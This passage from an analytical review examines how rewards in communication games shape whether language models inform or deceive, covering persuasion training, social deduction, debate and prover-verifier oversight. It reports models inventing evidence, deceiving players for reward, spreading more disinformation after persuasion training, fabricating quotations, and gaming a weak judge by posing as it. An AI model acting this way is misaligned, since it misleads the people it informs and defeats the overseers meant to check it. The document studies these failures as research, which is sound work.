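They preferred the game's choice in 78.1% of cases, the original favourite in 9.5%, and the remaining candidate in 12.4%. Random picks would have matched the game's choice a third of the time. If the sample is representative, the game improved about 13% of all utterances and made fewer than 2% worse.

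The researchers also tried a simpler method, which did less well. They gave a language model the dialogue and the same three candidates and asked it to choose the best. The students approved of 51.2% of the changes made by DeepSeek-V3, 44.0% of those made by Qwen2.5 and 36.7% of those made by Llama 3.1. The models were given the whole dialogue, but the students saw only one previous utterance, so some choices may have suited the longer conversation in ways the students could not see. The gap is still large, and it is the best evidence that estimating what a listener will infer improves on simply asking for the best utterance.

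It is less certain that the game caused the higher ratings of whole dialogues. Ye and colleagues attribute the gains over the intent-only system to better selection, since both systems choose intents in the same way. But the full system has the model write three candidate utterances at once, while the intent-only system has it write a single utterance after stating its intent. Writing several alternatives may improve all of them. The game kept the original policy's preferred candidate in five out of six turns, yet the ratings for argument and tactic rose by about 0.6 points.

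Changing one utterance can alter the rest of the dialogue, so a modest number of changes could have a large effect. An experimenter could separate the explanations by generating three candidates and always sending the original favourite. The study did not include this comparison, and its raters did not assess whole dialogues in which a language model had chosen the utterances.

### Intents and facts

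The students rated fit and quality, not whether a reader could recover the speaker's intent and strategy, so their ratings cannot measure how informative a message is. The system had recorded the true intent behind every utterance, so the researchers could have tested whether the game makes intents easier for an outside reader to recognise by asking the students to identify them in utterances generated with and without it. The higher clarity ratings are consistent with such an effect, but a sentence can be grammatical and well organised without making its purpose clear.

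Even if the receiver always identified the sender's strategy, that would not make the utterances truthful. One of the strategies for submitting a claim is "Strategic Overreach", which covers exaggerated or unsupported claims meant to test boundaries, shift the burden of proof or influence the court. Suppose a lawyer chooses this strategy and demands compensation for an injury that the evidence doesn't support. If the receiver recognises the demand as overreach, both players get the full payoff. They would get less if the lawyer made a modest, accurate claim, because the receiver would take it for the alternative strategy, "Well-grounded Claim".

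The rational speech act model excludes false messages by checking them against the state. When the state is an intent, this check measures only how well the utterance exemplifies that intent, so an unsupported demand scores well when the intent is overreach. The penalty for departing from the original policy doesn't correct this, because that policy is already prompted to carry out the chosen strategy and may also favour an exaggerated claim.

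The experiment did not test truthfulness in any other way. The law students' ratings of argument come closest to such a test, since an unsupported claim should lower them, but they covered whole dialogues and did not separate false statements from weak reasoning. All the agents worked from the same description of the case, so none had a private fact to reveal or conceal, and the dialogues could not show whether the game makes agents more open about what they know.

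Ye and colleagues justify the shared payoff by arguing that even opponents must understand each other to communicate efficiently. This is reasonable for a lawyer who wants the court to follow an objection, but a lawyer who exaggerates usually hopes the court will mistake the exaggeration for a well-grounded claim. The shared payoff rewards the lawyer when the court identifies the strategy, so the game removes the conflict of interest that would give a real speaker a reason to hide it.

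## Does rewarding influence on listeners produce information or persuasion?

LinguaGame selects among utterances a model has already written, whereas training can change what the model writes by rewarding it for how its words affect a listener. What the model learns depends on whether it is rewarded for making the listener better informed or more compliant.

### Two rewards

Let $\beta(s)$ be the probability that the receiver gives to state $s$ before a message, and $\beta(s\mid m)$ the probability afterwards. If $s^*$ is the true state, a truth-directed reward pays the sender for raising the receiver's belief in it:

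$$r_{\text{truth}}=\beta(s^*\mid m)-\beta(s^*).$$

A sender-directed reward pays for raising the probability of the action $a^+$ that the sender wants:

$$r_{\text{sender}}=\rho(a^+\mid m)-\rho(a^+).$$

Suppose a buyer thinks a product has a 50% chance of being good, and buys with a probability equal to that belief. A seller's pitch raises the belief to 80%. The sender-directed reward is 0.3 whether the product is good or bad, while the truth-directed reward is 0.3 if it is good and −0.3 if it is bad. Training on the sender-directed reward would make the pitch more common for every product, while training on the truth-directed reward would make it more common for good products and less common for bad ones.

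With a calibrated receiver, the truth-directed reward measures information. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{truth}}]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s\beta(s\mid m)^2\Big]-\sum_sP(s)^2,$$

which is zero if the messages never change the receiver's beliefs and positive otherwise. A seller who always revealed the quality would earn 0.5 on average.

Rewarding a sender for moving a credulous receiver towards the truth does not guarantee that the sender's messages are true. For example, a seller can tell a buyer that an inspector approved a car when no inspector has seen it. If the car happens to be good, the lie earns a positive reward because it moves the buyer towards the truth.

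### Finding the imposter

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a truth-directed reward. In its version of Among Us, four crewmates and one imposter move around a grid of rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the imposter, and the imposter wins by killing all but one of them. When somebody reports a body, each player speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens each time, and then everyone votes.

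Before the discussion and after every message, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the model's probabilities. These answers provide two training signals. For listening, each crewmate $k$ learns to name the true imposter $q$ by reducing the loss $-\log\beta_k(q)$. For speaking, a crewmate's reward is the rise in the crew's combined belief in the true imposter:

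$$r=\sum_k\beta_k(q\mid\text{after the message})-\sum_k\beta_k(q\mid\text{before}).$$

If three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to the true imposter, and an accusation raises them to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the speaker earns the total increase of 0.6, which includes the change in the speaker's own belief. The reward depends on the imposter's true identity, which a crewmate often doesn't know, so a sincere accusation of the wrong player loses reward. The imposter's reward is the negative of this amount, so it gains by making the crew less accurate.

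The researchers trained small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on different combinations of training signals. Untrained models of this size won fewer than 20% of games as crewmates, as did models with 7 billion parameters. Training on game results alone produced many more wins, but the crewmates voted for every player with about equal probability, even when training started from a model that had already learned to identify imposters. Adding the listening task raised the win rate sharply. Adding the speaking reward as well produced a relatively small further gain, bringing the win rate to twice that achieved with game results alone.

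Most of the benefit therefore came from better listening. The researchers suggest that listening also improved speech, because models with well-founded suspicions often shared them without being rewarded for it. When the researchers also trained the imposters, alternating with the crewmates, the crew's win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

The crewmates' messages became more focused with training. Untrained models rambled and invented a wider story, whereas trained ones accused a player directly or offered an apparent observation, such as that Green was leaving the room where the body lay. Some of these claims were false. In one game, Yellow found Purple's body, and Green announced that Red had killed Blue in a different room, but Blue was alive and spoke next. Red was still the imposter, and the crew voted Red out.

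If Green's claim made the others more suspicious of Red, it received the same reward as a true report with the same effect. The researchers report that crewmates often make up evidence and say whatever will convince the others to eject the right player. They don't know whether this comes from the poor memory of small models or would persist in larger ones. They also don't report how often statements were false, although an experimenter could check each claimed sighting against the program's record of every player's movements.

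When all the crewmates learned together in training, they sometimes stopped speaking altogether, a convention the imposter did not share. The imposter was then the only player to speak, and everyone voted against it. Silence identified the crewmates almost perfectly, but only until an imposter learned to stay silent too. The researchers prevented this convention by including a crewmate that did not learn during these games. They also penalised departures from the original language model, because the messages turned into random tokens when the penalty was too weak.

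### Role inference and influence

The Among Us experiment trained listening and speaking together, but Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained them separately in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. They used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which players must work out who belongs to a hidden team.

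Rewarding only wins and losses gave erratic results here too. In Werewolf, the share of games won reached about 88% during training but ended at about 38%. A win can follow from good reasoning or from an opponent's mistake, so a model learns little from it about which message helped.

Training on role inference alone was more reliable. The model read part of a game and predicted the players' hidden sides. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf, and other models also improved. Gains were largest when more evidence was available. In Avalon, accuracy rose from 58% to 71% for predictions at the first mission and from 41% to 80% at the third.

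The researchers trained a model to influence other players by having it play the Minion in One Night Werewolf. The Minion knows which player is the Werewolf and wins if the Werewolf escapes the vote. The model chose an innocent player as its target and earned reward when the others voted for that player rather than the Werewolf. The table gives the gains over training, apparently in percentage points.

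| Model playing the Minion | Votes for the Minion's target | Votes that miss the Werewolf | Wins for the Werewolf's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +36.5 | +48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +12.2 | +16.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +3.4 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

This setup rewards the sender, the Minion, for leading listeners to a belief that is always false. The other players are trying to find the Werewolf, so each vote that misses it is a mistake, and the Minion's gain directly measures their loss of accuracy. The effect was large in two models and small in the rest.

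A second influence task came from Avalon. The other players voted on a proposed team, read the trained model's message and voted again. Training increased the share of group decisions that matched the model's goal by 10.6 to 21.3 points. The repeated vote gives good evidence that the messages influenced the voters, but the figures don't measure whether they voted more wisely, because the model's goal may not be the right outcome for them.

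Role inference and influence thus improved under separate rewards, though the study does not report whether training one also improves the other. An experiment with prompts suggests that one can improve without the other. When Qwen3-4B played for the good side in Werewolf, it won 21% of games without extra instructions and 30% when told to keep track of who might be a werewolf. It won 12% when told only to plan how to influence the others, and 34% when given both instructions. A player who becomes more persuasive without getting better at identifying werewolves can lead its own side to eject an innocent player. But the influence prompt alone helped the other four models slightly or moderately.

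Zhang and colleagues combined the two rewards and let one model play every member of a side. The model was rewarded for predicting roles accurately, for moving other players' votes, and for events such as exiling an opponent. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. The model's influence kept improving even when its role inference became less consistent later in training.

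The trained model won between 72% and 96% of its games against werewolves played by nine other models, so it had not learned only to exploit one opponent. But its partners were always copies of itself. An accusation that convinces copies may not convince other players, and copies can develop private conventions, as the silent crew did. The win rate is also not a fully independent test, because training rewarded the model for exiling werewolves, and exiling all of them wins the game.

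Blind ratings of complete games also favoured the trained model, whose score for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70 out of 5. None of the five ratings measured truthfulness. The study describes the raters as human participants but also mentions an overlap between its evaluator and Qwen3.7-Plus, so a model may have supplied some of the ratings. The study calls one of its training curves a placeholder for an unfinished run.

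### What happens when the receiver learns too

When a sender is rewarded for its own payoff, the receiver may adapt and so avoid being deceived. In Condorelli and Furlan's *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (2023), a baseline without language, two reinforcement-learning algorithms repeatedly play Crawford and Sobel's game as sender and receiver, each learning from its own payoff. They learn strategies close to the most informative equilibrium.

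With a bias of 0.12, that equilibrium conveys 0.83 bits. Although the sender isn't rewarded for telling the truth and the receiver doesn't trust it at first, they learn to communicate about as much as their conflicting interests allow. This only works if the receiver learns too, because a sender would exaggerate to a receiver that always believed it.

Experiments on persuasion with language models differ in whether the receiver learns and whether the sender commits to a way of speaking, as the sender does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

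### Letters of recommendation

In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned that model into games played in ordinary language. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. A recruiter gains 1 point for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. The professor gains 1 point whenever the recruiter hires anyone.

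In theory, the professor does best by committing to recommend all the strong students and half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then strong with probability 1/2, which is just enough for the recruiter to hire, assuming it hires when indifferent. Two-thirds of the students get jobs. As with the prosecutor and the judge, the receiver gets information (about 0.25 bits) but doesn't benefit from it. The recruiter's average payoff is zero, the same as from hiring nobody, and its decisions are right two-thirds of the time in both cases.

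Li and colleagues represent commitment by including the instructions that shape the professor's letters, such as what tone to use, in the recruiter's prompt. Their method changes the players' instructions but not the models' parameters. A language model proposes new instructions for each player, the program plays sample games to estimate the payoffs, and an algorithm calculates how often each player should use each instruction. The program repeats these steps until neither side finds a better instruction.

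When a further step turned every letter into a clear recommendation or refusal, the results resembled the theoretical solution. Professors described all the strong students accurately and described some weak ones as strong. With unrestricted letters, performance was slightly worse. The closer a professor came to the theoretical optimum, the less the recruiter could have gained from reading the letters.

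The study measures honesty by how often the professor describes a strong student as strong, or the prosecutor describes a guilty defendant as guilty. In these cases the truth serves the sender's interests, so a selfish sender should also score 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training explains the models' perfect scores. A model without such training scored lower, but it had nothing to gain by understating a strong student's merits, so its lower score may reflect poorer play.

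Removing the commitment from the receiver's prompt had little effect on how often the sender lied. This is surprising, because a professor who isn't bound by a rule should recommend every weak student. Li and colleagues argue that a sender in repeated play needs a reputation for credibility, which can replace commitment. The recruiter may also have learned little from the commitment. An instruction to use a positive tone does not specify how often a weak student receives a glowing letter, which the recruiter needs to know to apply Bayes' rule.

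In another version of the game, the same two players met repeatedly and remembered earlier rounds. The sender was fairly honest at first, then learned that lying earned more reward, then lost reward when the receiver responded by ignoring its messages. After several such swings, it settled on a relatively low rate of lying. A receiver that remembers earlier rounds can therefore limit lying even when the sender isn't rewarded for honesty.

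### Winning agreement without commitment

In Cheng and You (2025), *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, the sender tries to win support for debatable claims, many of them from online debates. The receiver rates its opinion from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the sender's reward is how far that rating moves towards support. The framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, but in training the sender does not commit to a rule linking messages to states. It writes its message knowing the state, and the receiver sees no such rule.

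Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the sender. A larger Llama model served as the receiver and did not learn. In three-round conversations, the average gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Training also improved the sender's results with receivers that were not used in training, from 1.34 to 1.67 points with Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B.

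The choice of receiver mattered more than the sender's training. The untrained sender moved Mistral more than three times as far as the trained sender moved Llama. Since the arguments came from the same source, much of this difference must reflect how easily each receiver is swayed.

The experiment has no right answers for its contested claims, so its scores show that the sender became more persuasive but not whether the receiver's final opinions became more accurate. Cheng and You describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion that benefits the receiver, but the reward has no term for truth or benefit.

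### A seller who announces how often it lies

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, have the sender describe its own honesty during the conversation. A car seller might tell the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that the seller is lying about it. The buyer can put this number into Bayes' rule. If half of all cars are good and the seller always praises good cars, the probability that a praised car is good is

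$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.8}\approx0.56.$$

The method sets the stated odds to make acceptance as likely as possible while still giving the receiver a reason to accept. One version shows the calculation, and the other makes the same argument in everyday language. The researchers trained smaller models to imitate about 1,700 successful conversations by DeepSeek-V3.1. Choosing examples by success has much the same effect as rewarding the sender, because the model learns from whatever led to acceptance.

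When the sender knew the probabilities and payoffs, DeepSeek-V3.1 persuaded its receivers in 98% of cases with the version that showed the calculation, compared with 58% with a simple persuasive prompt. Imitation raised the success rate of a Qwen model with only 0.6 billion parameters from 51% to 95%. When the models had to infer the probabilities and payoffs, the everyday version worked better, and the simple prompt alone succeeded much more often than it had when the sender knew them.

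He et al. attribute the gains to genuine Bayesian reasoning by the receivers. But the receivers' conclusions are only as accurate as the odds the seller announces, and nothing makes the seller stick to those odds. Suppose 30% of cars are good and a buyer needs a probability of at least 1/2 to buy. The seller praises every car but claims to praise only the good ones and three in seven of the bad ones. A buyer who believes this calculates a probability of 1/2 that a praised car is good, buys every car and is right only 30% of the time, the same as a buyer who takes the praise at face value.

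The buyer calculates correctly but mistakenly treats the seller's statement about its honesty as a commitment, when it is only more cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge can rely on the same calculation because the prosecutor cannot depart from his rule. He et al. measure success by how often receivers accept, so persuading someone to accept a bad offer counts in the sender's favour.

### Sales, votes and engagement

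El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) used simulated audiences to train language models to sell products, win elections and attract engagement on social media. It measured the models' false claims as well as their gains.

| Setting | Gain for the sender | Change in misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
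| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These problems arose even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The result resembles Yu's finding that competing sellers fabricated product claims despite instructions to be honest, except that here training made the problem worse.

The percentages do not show how common the false claims were. A rate of 1%, for example, would still be under 3% after an increase of 188.6%. The results also don't establish that false claims caused the extra sales or votes. Training favours whole messages, so a message may have succeeded because it was vivid or specific and also happened to contain a false claim. Repeating the training without any message that contains a false claim would help to show whether the false claims were a by-product, in which case sales would rise just as much, or whether the models had been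 succeeding through deception, in which case most of the gain would disappear.

### When persuasion informs

A reward for persuasion can also teach a model to supply relevant facts. Cheng and You describe an old disagreement about advertising and propaganda, in which some writers stress manipulation by elites and others argue that even interested parties provide useful information. Their results partly support the second view. The most common strategies in the models' messages were evidence, credibility and impact, and the trained sender gave more information than the untrained one. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people's answers became more accurate when Claude argued for correct answers.

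A list of strategies doesn't show that the information was true, however, since an invented murder in Among Us would count as evidence. Cheng and You also planned to measure how much each message revealed about the state, but they measured the similarity between messages instead and took greater variety as a sign of more adaptive disclosure. A sender that invents a new story in every round would score well on variety while revealing nothing about the state.

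Measuring acceptance separately for good and bad offers would give a clearer answer. Suppose half the offers are good and half are bad, and a receiver initially accepts half of each kind. Three trained senders then each raise overall acceptance from 50% to 70%, but in different ways.

| What the sender learned | Good offers accepted | Bad offers accepted | All offers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
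| To explain what is good about good offers | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| To sound convincing about any offer | 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| To hide the faults of bad offers | 50% | 90% | 70% | 30% |

All three senders would have the same success rate, but only the first would help the receiver. The cases from He and colleagues would allow this comparison, since each case specifies the possible states and the receiver's payoff in each state.

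Checking the sender's statements is also necessary, because the receiver's accuracy can rise even when those statements are false. A crew that ejects the right player on invented evidence still learns to trust a source that will mislead it when that source suspects the wrong player. But checking statements isn't sufficient. A seller who knows three good facts and seven bad ones about a car can mention only the good ones, and a buyer who took those as typical would overpay even though every statement was true. A buyer who knew that the seller had a full report could draw conclusions from what was missing, as the concert hall does from a pianist's silence.

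Zhang and colleagues warn that rewarding persuasion may increase influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. They propose judging separately whether an agent understands the situation, whether its message has the intended effect, and whether that effect serves an appropriate goal. Training could combine a truth-directed reward, to discourage misleading selections of true facts, with a penalty for false statements, to discourage invented evidence. Both require the trainer to know the true state and check the sender's claims, which is easy in a game whose program records everything but much harder in an ordinary conversation.

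## Which rules of the game make truthful messages pay?

A trainer who can't compare each message with the true state can instead change the game so that false messages bring the sender a lower reward. The receiver might check the sender's reasoning, listen to an opponent, compare the report with another agent's, or punish lies discovered later. These methods don't require the receiver to know the state in advance, but each depends on conditions that language models don't always meet.

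### Checking the reasoning

If a sender earns a reward whenever the receiver accepts its answer to a maths problem, it will call every answer correct, so that claim carries no information. The sender's reasoning can still be informative, because an argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake, and a receiver who finds the mistake can reject the answer. The sender earns more by telling the truth if the receiver accepts its most convincing true message more often than its most convincing false one.

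In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models this way on grade-school maths. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely it is to be right. The prompt gives the prover one of two roles. A helpful prover gets the highest reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover gets it for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. In each round, the researchers train a verifier on solutions from earlier provers and then train the prover against it.

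The verifier should accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (soundness). In theory, it has both properties in an equilibrium where it moves first. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but real models are more limited, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested soundness directly by training new sneaky provers to attack each verifier.

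Verifiers pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack after the initial round, while those with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4. One of the attacks rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, and counted as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. So a weak verifier does not make truthfulness advantageous until it has learned from many attempts to fool it. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes.

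The researchers also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only to be correct made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. Their accuracy rose over the rounds with the helpful prover and fell with the sneaky one, although the second result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training made true messages easier to check and false ones more misleading. But because training also used the known answers to reward the helpful prover, the experiment doesn't show that checking alone would have made the prover truthful.

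Making solutions easy to check reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner's prover solved 60% of the problems, while a model trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kim and Lee split the work between a solver, trained only for correctness, and a translator that rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form while keeping its answer. In their tests on small, older models, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time and the translations 56.9%. An ordinarily trained prover reached only 22.3%, perhaps partly because it could not reason before writing its proof.

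Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator keeps the solver's wrong answers, so its messages are no more truthful than the solver's, and about 43% of them give a wrong answer. Any benefit to the receiver depends on how many of these errors the verifier catches.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extend the theory to exchanges with one or more provers and test it on a code-checking task. Human verifiers are harder to fit into this theory. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest model may fail to answer a legitimate question. Either failure makes true messages less likely to be accepted, which reduces the reward for sending them.

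### An opponent

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge. An opponent who gains when the sender loses has a reason to point out the sender's mistakes. Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so being right raises the sender's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. If the opponent's objections lower these rates to 85% and 30%, the difference grows to 55 points. But if the opponent can talk the judge out of any answer, the sender gains nothing by being right.

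The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Many experiments assign that adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always followed the advice would be right only half the time. Debaters with assigned sides also claim that their answer is right whether or not it is. In both cases, the judge can learn which answer is right only from the quality of the arguments.

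*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) assigned Claude Opus 4.5 to argue for true or false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. In some runs, the prompt gave a model judge a true or false general belief about the topic beforehand.

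| Judge | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a true belief | 92% → 75% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 11% → 21% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

Debate informed the people who read it, although they started ten points below those who had one adviser, which left them more room to improve. Their more confident judgments were also more often right. In a larger sample that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of all judgments made after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

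For Claude Sonnet 4, debate mainly strengthened the belief assigned in the prompt, whether true or false. A single adviser changed the model's answer more often, but in both directions, so accuracy did not improve overall. Results varied for other models. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which means the wrong side often persuaded a judge that had started with the right answer.

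Earlier results were more favourable to debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy for all five types of judge, by up to 19 points. The best judges, language models given human personas, were right 78.5% of the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, identify a possible reason for such differences. They compared debate with a stronger baseline, in which an adviser argues for its own answer to a coding or logic problem. Their version of debate adds a critic, which then decides whether to agree with that answer. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no effect in the other two.

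The score was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. This score can change even if the judge gains no information. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 50% of all answers at random scores 0.50, while one that accepts 90% at random scores 0.40. But in this case the share of wrong answers the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. A judge that had only become stricter would have rejected more of both, so the critic's messages were informative.

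In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges checked less themselves when a critic was present. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, for example, checked the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in any pairing.

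This critic was free to agree, so the gains may come from a competent second opinion rather than from opposed interests. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also suggests that conflict isn't essential. In 10 of 12 conditions, weak judges were more accurate when two advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated.

### Does the truthful side have an advantage?

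Debate relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, which supports the assumption as long as those beliefs are true. But in one experiment by Jones and colleagues, arguing for the truth significantly helped human persuaders and had no significant effect for language models. Those persuaders had no opponent to expose false claims, so the result is a reason for caution about single advisers more than about debate.

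*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) proposes measuring failures of this assumption by counting how often a persuasive but wrong agent wins and weighting each mistaken verdict by the judge's confidence. Two protocols with the same accuracy can then score differently if the judge is more confident in its mistakes under one of them.

Training gives debaters much more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In debate, a second copy of the model wrote a short critique before the judge decided, and its reward was the share of verdicts against the solver.

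Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and did not collapse afterwards. Rewarding the solver directly for right answers gave an accuracy of 77.3%. Even when the solver was prompted to give wrong answers, training restored its accuracy to about the usual peak.

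The critic's messages did not become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it got no reward for doing so and almost stopped. In early experiments without a word limit, it won on nearly every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made the judge more reliable, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive.

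Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, much like the truth-directed reward for crewmates in Among Us. The critic learned slowly, even though it had learned to classify solutions accurately in a separate test. A model that can identify the truth and is rewarded for conveying it may therefore still struggle to convince the judge. Debate training made the solver's answers true more often but did not stop the critic from making false claims.

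### Scoring against another agent's report

If nobody can check a claim or argue against it, a designer can pay each agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's. Economists call this peer prediction. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and two inspectors examine it separately. Each gets an impression that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. An inspector who gets a good impression should expect the other to have one too with probability

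$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68.$$

The designer treats a report of "good" as a forecast that the other inspector will say "good" with probability $p=0.68$, and a report of "bad" as a forecast of $p=0.32$. The designer then pays $1-(x-p)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the other inspector says "good" and 0 if not. If the other inspector is honest, an honest report earns 0.78 on average and a dishonest one 0.65. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, even though the designer never learns the product's quality.

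But if both inspectors always say "good", each earns 0.90 and neither gains by changing. This is babbling again, and here it earns more than honesty. The same problem arises if the designer pays 1 whenever the reports match. One remedy is to subtract from this payment the rate at which the agents' reports match when they are about different products. An agent that always says "good" matches equally often in both cases and earns nothing.

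| What both inspectors report | Payment for matching | Payment after subtraction | Bits about quality per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their impression | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Always "good" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of their impression | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| "Good" if the box is glossy | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the advantage of babbling, but a reversed code still pays as much as an honest one. The last row is more worrying for language models. In it, half the boxes are glossy, whatever the quality of the product inside. Both inspectors see the gloss perfectly, so they earn more by reporting it than by reporting their imperfect impressions of quality. Copies of one model may share many such cues, including mistakes, and agreeing on a shared mistake pays as much as agreeing on the truth.

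Deliberation experiments by Carro and colleagues show that language models can come to agree more without becoming more accurate, even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges read a debate and then discussed it. Judges in the minority switched sides 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Minority judges whose prompt had given them a true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those given a false belief switched to the right answer 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

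Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. This suggests that agents scored against each other should come from different models, because different models are less likely to make the same errors. Collecting the agents' reports before they talk would also prevent them from conforming to each other.

In Hao and colleagues' general framework for payments of this kind, a designer adds a transfer $t_i$ to each agent's own payoff $u_i$, chosen so that the intended strategy maximises the expected value of $u_i+t_i$. The inspectors in the example have no other stake in what they report, but a seller on commission does, so the peer score has to be large enough to outweigh the commission. Honest reporting beats lying by 0.36 after the subtraction, so if a seller gains 10 from a lie, the score must be multiplied by more than about 28.

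Hao and colleagues suggest future research on communication protocols that reward truthful messages. Anyone testing these protocols on language models would need to know the true state, because agents can agree with each other without being better informed.

### Reputation and penalties

Suppose a lie gains the sender $g$, the receiver detects it with probability $d$, and detection costs the sender $L$. An honest sender with a payoff of $v$ would expect $v+g-dL$ from lying, so honesty pays if

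$$g<dL.$$

In a single exchange, $L$ could be a fine or a reduction in reward. In repeated play, it can be the loss of future trust. Suppose an honest sender earns $v$ in every round, a receiver who detects a lie ignores the sender for ever, and the sender values each round at $\delta$ times the one before. Then

$$L=v(\delta+\delta^2+\cdots)=\frac{\delta v}{1-\delta}.$$

With $v=1$, $g=3$ and $\delta=0.9$, the loss is 9, so the sender does better by being honest if the receiver detects more than a third of lies. With $\delta=0.7$, the loss is only about 2.3, and the sender does better by lying even if detection is certain. A loss that deters lies with a small gain may not deter one with a larger $g$. In Sobel's model, for example, the enemy lies once the stakes are high enough.

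A detector can also accuse honest senders. If it flags a true message with probability $f$, the condition becomes

$$g<(d-f)L.$$

Suppose a lie gains 10 and the penalty is 40. A detector that catches half of all lies and never makes a false accusation deters lying, because the expected penalty is 20. If it also flags 30% of true messages, lying raises the expected penalty by only 8, from 12 to 20, so the sender still does better by lying. A larger penalty would deter lying again, but honest senders would also lose more when falsely accused. If the detector flags true and false messages equally often, no penalty can deter lying. A weak model that accepts invented quotations as real, as the judge did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, would therefore be a poor choice for deciding penalties.

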